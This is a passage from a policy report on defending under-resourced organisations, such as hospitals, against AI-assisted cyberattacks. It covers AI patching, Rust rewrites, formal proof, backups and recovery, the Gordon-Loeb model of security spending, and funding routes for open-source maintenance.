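Shirudo is of little direct use to most weak organisations. In production it needs a specially modified Linux kernel and a TPM 2.0 chip, which many old machines lack. It also needs someone who can judge whether a shield is safe. A hospital is more likely to benefit through a cloud company or software supplier that uses Shirudo on its own machines. Bisi, who had tried only the training exercise, stresses that the tool does not replace patching. A manager who sees the shield as a solution may put off the patch, and a slightly different exploit may then get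 through.

Old equipment can get a cruder form of the same protection from outside. A network filter in front of a hospital scanner can drop traffic that matches a known exploit, without changes to the scanner. The filter fails if it can't read encrypted traffic or if the attacker rewrites the exploit enough to avoid a match. AI models make that rewriting easy, so the filter should accept only the few kinds of message the scanner needs, instead of trying to list every attack.

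### Patches written by AI

AI can also write the permanent fix. The US defence research agency DARPA tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems worked without human help on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of those (80%). They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied 11 patches for those. The average cost was about $152 per task.

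At that price, a draft patch is rarely too expensive. The contest was also easier for AI than ordinary maintenance is. The systems mostly dealt with flaws that software can confirm by triggering a crash or another clear signal, and the organisers could test whether a patch stopped the exploit without breaking the program. To fix a missing permission check, someone first has to decide who should have permission. Maintainers have already encountered this problem with AI-written patches that fix the wrong thing.

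AI patching could be most useful for old software whose maker has gone out of business. If someone still has the source code, a model could repair a program that wouldn't be worth paying people to fix. But somebody would still have to test the new version, distribute it and help users when it fails.

### Safer languages and formal proof

Rewriting old software in a memory-safe language can prevent most memory errors. In older languages such as C and C++, a mistake can let a program read or write memory outside the space set aside for it, as in the NSS flaw that Anthropic's model found. Attackers can often use such mistakes to take control. Microsoft and Google's Chrome team each reported that about 70% of their serious flaws were of this kind. Rust, a memory-safe language, rejects many programs with these errors before they can run and stops others when they try to access memory outside the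 allowed space.

Developers can make old software safer without replacing all of it by writing new code in memory-safe languages such as Rust. Google began doing this for most new Android code and kept much of the old code. The share of Android's vulnerabilities that came from memory mistakes fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. This worked because new code tends to have the most flaws, while people gradually find and fix those in old code. Developers of systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux systems, have taken the same approach. Whittaker (2026), in *systemd Enters the Rust Era With Version 263-rc1*, reports that their first Rust component sits beside the existing C code.

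Leaving old code alone is harder to justify now that AI models find flaws that people had missed for years. AI also makes rewriting it much less work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), by Jarred Sumner, describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the language Zig to Rust. Zig leaves much of the responsibility for memory to the programmer. Claude ported about 535,000 lines in 11 days, supervised by one engineer. At 100 finished lines a day, one programmer would have needed more than 20 years.

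Bun was a favourable case. It had extensive tests, so Claude could keep checking whether the new version behaved like the old one. Its developers knew the code well, and its owner, Anthropic, also makes Claude. A hospital's laboratory program from 2004 may have no tests and no surviving author, and the hospital may not have the source code. If the program controls a medical device, a regulator may also have to approve the new version.

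A rewrite in Rust also leaves many weaknesses in place. If the old program fails to check permissions, a faithful translation will too, and a stolen password still works. Programmers can switch off some of Rust's checks in sections marked "unsafe", where memory mistakes can return. A program that stops safely can also cause an outage. In November 2025, a Rust program at Cloudflare stopped when it read a configuration file that had grown past a limit, and many websites went down for hours.

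Rewriting an old program may introduce new errors. Old programs have undocumented quirks that other programs rely on. In October 2025 the Linux distribution Ubuntu replaced a set of basic commands with Rust versions. The new date command mishandled an option that gives a file's age, so some machines stopped checking automatically for security updates. Running both versions on the same real inputs and comparing the results would catch many such differences, but catching one triggered by an input that turns up once a year would take much longer than 11 days.

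Formal proof gives stronger guarantees than a safer language. Developers specify exactly what a program must do, then write a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that the code always does it. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Its developers completed the main proof in 2009, after about 20 person-years of work on roughly 8,700 lines of C. DARPA later had a red team attack an unmanned helicopter that used seL4. The team started with control of one part of the computer but could not reach the flight controls.

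AI models can now write long computer-checked proofs, so proving software correct should take much less labour. Writing the specification is harder to automate. A proof can show that a hospital's login system follows its rules, but not that the rules are right. The seL4 proof also assumes that the hardware works correctly, and a proof about one program does not prevent mistakes by a careless administrator. For now, proof is best suited to small components that everything else depends on, such as encryption code or the barrier between two sections of a network. Weak organisations would get these verified components in products they already buy.

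### Recovery when every other layer fails

New Zealand's agency tells organisations to assume that attackers will get in. Organisations then need a way to rebuild their systems and a way to keep working in the meantime.

A backup helps only if the attacker can't reach it. In 2017 the NotPetya malware destroyed all but one copy of the database that controlled access to the shipping company Maersk's network. The surviving copy was in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the office offline. Maersk used it to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in about ten days. Any organisation can get the same protection deliberately by keeping one copy disconnected, or in storage that even an administrator can't erase for a fixed period.

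Restoring data takes longer than people expect. Copying 50 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second link takes almost five days, even if nothing goes wrong. Recent backups can also restore an intruder's access. Intruders were inside the systems of Ireland's health service for eight weeks, so a backup from the previous month could have restored their access along with the patient records. It is safer to reinstall programs from clean copies and restore only the data from backups.

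Manual operation keeps essential services going while an organisation restores its systems after an attack. When ransomware hit the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro in 2019, the company refused to pay and ran many of its plants by hand. The attack still cost it roughly $70 million.

Hospitals can do less when they have to work by hand. In June 2024 ransomware disabled Synnovis, a laboratory company that serves several London hospitals, and staff could no longer match patients' blood at the usual speed. They used type O blood instead, which most patients can safely receive, so the health service had to appeal for donors across the country. The hospitals also postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments. Hospitals therefore have to plan which treatments they will stop during an outage, as well as how they will continue the others on paper.

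Backups don't stop criminals from threatening to publish stolen records. Organisations can reduce this risk by deleting records that nobody needs, which leaves fewer to steal.

Chichester calls rehearsing for an attack the most useful single step an organisation can take. Rehearsal needs no new technology and works equally well against human attackers and AI agents. A hospital could begin by running one ward on paper for a morning to check whether staff can find the forms.

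## Who pays for defensive research and maintenance?

Other people do much of the work that protects a weak organisation, such as repairing free software or finding safer ways to write it. Most organisations that benefit pay nothing towards this work. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026) reports that many websites went down in October 2026 because of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind nearly 70% of the web. *El software que mueve el 70% de la web tiene un solo* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that the foundation that supports PHP had one full-time employee, 14 part-time contributors and income from donations.

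### How much a firm will spend

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, two accounting professors at the University of Maryland, published what became the standard model of security spending. A firm that spends nothing extra has a probability v of a breach, which would cost it L. If it spends z, one version of the model puts the probability of a breach at:

v / (az + 1)

Here a measures how much protection each pound buys. The firm wants the lowest total of spending and expected loss, which it reaches when it spends:

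(√(vaL) − 1) / a

A hypothetical firm with v = 0.5 and a = 0.00001 stands to lose £1 million from a breach. It spends about £124,000 on security and accepts a 22% risk of a breach, because each extra pound spent would reduce its expected loss by less than a pound. If a breach would also cost its customers and suppliers £3 million, applying the formula to the full £4 million loss raises the spending to about £347,000 and lowers the risk to 11%.

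| | Firm counts only its own loss | Firm counts everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | £124,000 | £347,000 |
| Risk of a breach | 22% | 11% |
| Firm's expected loss | £224,000 | £112,000 |
| Others' expected loss | £671,000 | £335,000 |
| Total cost to everyone | £1,018,000 | £794,000 |

The extra £224,000 of spending prevents about £447,000 of expected harm, but only £112,000 of that benefit goes to the firm. The firm would therefore lose money by spending the amount that is best for society as a whole.

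Under the formula with these values, a firm that stands to lose £200,000 or less spends nothing extra, however much others would lose. The maintainer of a free library falls below this threshold, since she loses almost nothing herself when criminals use a flaw in her code. If she fixes the flaw anyway, she does so for reasons the model does not include.

Executives behave much as the model predicts. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues interviewed senior managers for *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015) and found that the managers gave little or no weight to harm to others. Many firms may not even spend enough to protect themselves. The firms in four case studies, including the retailer Target and the bank JPMorgan Chase, raised their security spending sharply only after a major breach.

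Gordon and Loeb showed that, for the kinds of formula they studied, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on security, which is £184,000 for the invented firm. That limit assumes the attacker does not react. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also weighs costs and benefits, and finds that the spending recommended under the original model is generally too low. In some cases, the defender should spend almost as much as it could lose.

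The original model is also static. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends it to attacks that arrive in bursts, as the autumn's AI-assisted attacks seem to have done. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (Percia David, Mermoud and Gilliard, 2021) accounts for new technology, which can reduce the optimal level of spending. A hospital might reasonably delay buying an expensive security scanner if AI will soon do the same job for much less.

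The model also does not cover attackers who move on to an easier target. If one firm's defences divert attackers to other firms, firms can spend too much on security overall. Repairs to shared software do not have this problem, because they also protect the other firms that use it. This makes shared software one of the best uses for outside money.

### Cash, credits and pledges

AI companies have made the largest recent announcements, but they mostly offer credits for using their own models. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing and its other participants, compared with $4 million in donations. In August, it added the Defender Advantage Fund, which offers $35 million in credits to organisations that patch open-source software, automate that work or try more ambitious defences.

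| Money announced in 2026 | Amount | Form | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic to the Python Software Foundation | $1.5 million over two years | Cash | Agreed in January |
| AI and technology companies to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF | $12.5 million | Cash | Announced in March as grants |
| Glasswing credits | Up to $100 million | Credits | Committed in April |
| Glasswing donations | $4 million | Cash | Described as made by August |
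| Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million | Credits | Starting with a few pilot grants |
| Apache's Responsible AI Initiative | $10 million goal | Mostly still to raise | $1.75 million given at the start |

At Glasswing's prices, the $100 million in credits buys 800 billion output tokens from Mythos Preview, enough for an enormous amount of searching and many draft patches, but it cannot pay a maintainer to read them. The $4 million in cash pays for 20 years of an engineer's work at $200,000 a year. If checking and fixing each of the roughly 28,000 findings in Anthropic's queue took one person a day, the job would take about 127 years of work and cost $25 million.

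Anthropic may also have announced one gift twice, in which case some of these sums overlap. The $12.5 million came from five corporate groups: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft (with GitHub) and OpenAI. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gave $2.5 million, exactly a fifth. If Anthropic gave the same, its share would match the $2.5 million in Glasswing donations that, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, went to the same two recipients.

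The remaining $1.5 million of the $4 million went to the Apache Software Foundation, which looks after hundreds of open-source projects. This seems to be most of the starting money for the Responsible AI Initiative, which the foundation plans to run for at least three years. Another $250,000 came from Alpha-Omega, which gets its money from the technology companies. Adding up the announcements would therefore count some of the same money more than once.

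The Linux Foundation announced the $12.5 million as grant funding, but Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* calls it a pledge, which means it may not have been paid yet. Donors could clear this up by publishing what they have paid, to whom and for what.

Alpha-Omega, a security fund within the Linux Foundation, is the clearest example of funding that leads to repairs. Its grants pay for full-time security engineers, audits and better release tools. In May 2026 it began placing engineers inside open-source communities, including those behind PHP, Rust and the Linux kernel. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* describes how these engineers check findings before passing them on, help write fixes and handle surges of reports, which are the tasks maintainers have the least time for.

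Companies can also contribute their employees' time. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, so the maintainers had far less to read.

The largest sum funds a service for paying customers. Poireault (2026) reports in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* that IBM and Red Hat backed Lightwell, their service for fixing open-source packages, with $5 billion. Lightwell concentrates on the versions that Red Hat's business customers use. Other users benefit to the extent that the fixes get back to the original projects.

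### Public money and philanthropy

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency is unusual in paying for ordinary maintenance. The government set up the agency's forerunner in 2022 and by late 2024 had put more than €23 million into about 60 open-source technologies. In October 2026 the agency funded research on Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. OpenJS Foundation's *Sovereign Tech Agency Invests in OpenJS* explains that researchers will sort flaws by risk and test whether developers can safely fix some of them in public. If they can, maintainers would avoid the extra work of fixing those flaws in secret.

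American research agencies have tended to fund new tools. DARPA paid $8.5 million in prizes in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, where teams could earn up to three times as many points for patching a flaw as for finding one. DARPA's TRACTOR programme supports automatic translation from C to Rust. In 2024 the health research agency ARPA-H announced more than $50 million for UPGRADE, which aims to help hospitals find and patch flaws across their equipment. These programmes can produce useful inventions, but research grants normally end too early to pay for a decade of maintenance.

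Meanwhile, CISA, the main American agency for helping infrastructure operators, has lost nearly 1,000 employees, about a third of its workforce, since President Trump returned to office, according to Greig (2026) in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*. Its acting director planned to hire 300. McKay (2026) wrote in November, in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*, that the agency had scaled back its help to infrastructure operators.

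The president's 2027 budget would cut CISA by a further $707 million, according to AFCEA's *U.S. Administration Proposes $707 Million Cut in CISA Programs*. Clark and Mannix (2026) reported in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* that this could require another 900 layoffs. Congress sets the budget, so the figure is only a proposal, and part of the cut would come from election security and school safety. Even so, it is more than 50 times the technology companies' $12.5 million, so private gifts on the present scale could not replace a public agency.

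Philanthropy provides less money than government but is freer to fund unglamorous work. Craig Newmark, founder of the website Craigslist, has pledged $100 million for American cybersecurity, including infrastructure protection and public education. A foundation can support a volunteer programme for rural water companies without waiting for a law or expecting a profit, but its priorities can change whenever its donor's do.

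### Comparing the funding routes

Each way of raising money favours some kinds of work over others.

| Route | Does it pay for finding flaws? | Does it pay for fixing them? |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Yes, if the funder chooses | Yes, including salaries |
| Bounties | Yes, this is their main purpose | Seldom |
| Procurement rules | Partly, through required testing | Yes, in products that governments buy |
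| Levies on AI developers | Depends on how the fund spends them | Depends on how the fund spends them |
| Liability | Indirectly | Yes, in commercial products |
| Insurance | Partly, when insurers scan customers | Mostly pays for recovery |

Grants suit free software because there is nobody to bill. Gordon and colleagues found that executives also rated cost sharing, direct grants and tax relief as the incentives most likely to make their own firms spend more. Subsidising commercial firms is expensive, however. To get the invented firm to spend £347,000, the government would have to pay three quarters of the bill, or £260,000, which is more than the £224,000 of extra spending it would get. Part of the subsidy would replace money the firm would have spent on security anyway.

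It is also unclear how much grants improve security. In *O$$ security*, a proof of concept, Messieh (2024) looked for a correlation between open-source projects' funding and their security practices. Even a strong correlation would not show that funding improves security, because well-run projects are probably better at raising money. Grants also favour organisations with the staff to apply for them. It's FOSS complains in *Anthropic Just Handed Apache $1.5M to Secure the Open Source Stack* that large gifts go to established foundations while equally important small projects struggle.

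A bounty pays only for results, and anyone can compete for it. This worked well when few people could find flaws. Now that models find them easily, a bounty can attract more reports than a project can read. The curl project ended its paid bounty in January 2026 after a flood of poor AI-written reports. Report quality has since improved, but Poireault reported that the OpenSSL team's security inbox had grown from about nine messages a month to about 70. Paying instead for a tested fix that the maintainer accepts would help, though she would still have to review every proposed fix. HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty has tried a partial remedy, giving 20% of each reward to the project and 80% to the finder.

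Procurement rules use money that governments are already spending. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommends that federal agencies and contractors apply new security requirements to software they buy, starting six months after the criteria are ready. The HackerOne commentary in CyberScoop goes further, proposing rules that reward companies for helping to fix the open-source components they use. That would pass some public money down to maintainers who have no government contract. Procurement rules could do harm, however, if they become a checklist. Gordon and colleagues showed that a rule makes a firm less secure if it diverts money from a fixed budget that the firm already spends well.

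A levy would make AI developers help pay for the work their models create, just as American chemical and oil companies pay taxes that fund toxic waste cleanup. A 0.1% levy on $100 billion of annual revenue would raise $100 million, eight times the March grants, and the money would not depend on donors choosing to give. But a national levy would miss many foreign developers, including those of the Chinese models that most Artex attackers used. Defenders would also pay part of it through higher prices. A levy therefore makes much more sense as a steady source of money for a maintenance fund than as a way to discourage attacks.

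Liability would close the gap in the Gordon-Loeb example, because a firm that had to compensate others for their £3 million in losses would choose to spend £347,000 without a subsidy. The EU's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and a maker can be liable for failing to supply security updates. The rules exempt free software developed outside a commercial activity, so a company that builds a volunteer's library into its product bears the risk. The company should bear it, because it earns money from the library.

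These rules still leave much of the gap open. People can claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but a business can't claim for lost trade. Victims also have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, which is hard after an attack that used several weaknesses. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will also require a manufacturer that repairs a flaw in an open-source component to share the code with the component's maintainer.

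Insurance can reward good security if the insurer checks for it. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (2017) quotes the US Department of Homeland Security's argument that insurers can offer more cover to firms that take precautions and base premiums on how well firms protect themselves. Without such checks, insurance can weaken the incentive to spend on security. If a policy with a flat premium covers £800,000 of the invented firm's £1 million loss, the firm bears only £200,000 and spends nothing extra. Insurers also have little reason to repair a free software library, since most of the benefit would go to their competitors' customers.

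Of these routes, grants and liability do the most to get software repaired. Companies that sell software can be held liable for its flaws, and grants can pay for repairs by people who give their software away.

### Proposals with a price

*The Great Refactor* (2025), by Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry, asks the US government for $100 million to move 100 million lines of important open-source code to Rust by 2030, mostly with AI. At that rate of a dollar a line, the 11-day conversion of the Bun project would have cost about $535,000. The budget looks plausible for producing the code, since models have improved greatly since 2025. It looks less plausible for getting the code adopted, because each project's maintainers have to accept the new version and look after it. If they refuse, the government will have paid for a safer copy that nobody installs. A sensible funder would start with small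 components whose maintainers want the change, and reserve part of the budget for later maintenance.

Europe's main proposal is to fund maintenance. A 2025 feasibility study that GitHub commissioned from OpenForum Europe and its partners suggested an EU version of Germany's agency, with at least €350 million from the next seven-year EU budget. This is about €50 million a year, enough to employ a few hundred engineers. The money would go to existing projects, so it could start helping sooner than rewriting software would, but it would not remove whole classes of mistake.

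Executive Order 14409 offers much less. The order, published in the Federal Register, gave the White House budget office 30 days to determine whether existing grant programmes had money available for applicants "developing advanced AI vulnerability detection". It names no sum, and any money found would come from other uses. That money would also fund finding flaws, which AI has already made cheap. The same review could have helped maintainers if the order had also covered repair.

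CSIS asks Congress to fund repairs in open-source software, small businesses and local utilities, and suggests a nonprofit that could pool expertise and provide ongoing support. These priorities fit the evidence better, but CSIS doesn't estimate their cost, which makes them easier to endorse than to budget for.

### Does defensive research teach attackers?

One objection to paying for this work is that attackers can use it too, and this objection is strong for tools that carry out attacks. The AI frameworks that criminals used in autumn 2026 came from work meant for red teams, and taking Artex's code offline did not remove the copies.

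Whether funding a better tool for finding software flaws helps defenders depends largely on who gets the tool. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, an attacker has an average of 1.6 zero-days when each side has found two of a program's ten flaws. If a grant produces a better tool that only the defender has, and the defender's total rises to four, the attacker's average falls to 1.2. If the researchers publish the tool and both sides reach four, the average rises to 2.4.

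Much defensive research is of little use to attackers. They learn almost nothing from a proof that a login system follows its rules, or from a backup that an administrator can't erase. A patch does reveal the flaw it fixes, but leaving the flaw in place is no safer when attackers have models that can find it. Funders can therefore support repairs and safer components openly, and be more careful with tools that write exploits.

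Researchers can limit the risk of a tool that searches for software flaws without keeping it secret. They can give it first to the maintainers of the most widely used programs, then publish it once those maintainers have fixed what it finds. Anthropic's approach is to let customers receive a patch or an alert without being able to instruct the model that produced it. This keeps some dangerous abilities from attackers, but it also prevents outside researchers from improving the tool or checking its work. Grants that pay for both finding and fixing flaws reduce the risk further, because fewer known flaws are left unrepaired.

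### Depending on AI companies

The companies that give most of the new money also sell the models that fill maintainers' inboxes with reports. Their gifts are welcome, and they have some responsibility to help. But a foundation that relies on them may hesitate to criticise their reports or refuse their scans, even if no donor asks it to keep quiet. Donors are also likely to favour software their own businesses use. A project that builds its security work around free Claude credits will have to pay or start again when the credits run out.

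Government money has conditions too. In October 2025 the Python Software Foundation withdrew its application for a $1.5 million grant from the US National Science Foundation because the terms would have restricted its diversity programmes. Three months later it accepted the same amount from Anthropic (Willison, 2026). For the foundation, the company's money was less restrictive. Public support can also disappear quickly, as CISA's cuts show.

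Projects are safer with several kinds of donor than with one ideal donor. Pooled funds such as Alpha-Omega help because projects get their grants from the fund and have less reason to please any one company, although the companies could still all cut back in the same bad year. Commitments of five years or more would let projects hire people instead of buying short bursts of help. Companies that give credits could let projects spend them on any developer's model, and could add cash worth a fixed share of the credits, perhaps a fifth. At that rate, Glasswing's $100 million in credits would have come with $20 million to pay people.

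Maintainers don't expect this to happen by itself. Robin Bender Ginn, who runs the OpenJS Foundation, said in November that the foundation was "running on fumes", in an interview with Politico quoted in Slashdot's *Will AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Lead to Better Funding for Critical Open Source Projects?* (2026). Some people hope that the autumn's attacks will prompt an intervention, but Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, was "a bit pessimistic" and worried that people would not care enough to act. The case studies of firms give his worry some support, because they show that firms spend more after a serious breach but spend it on themselves.
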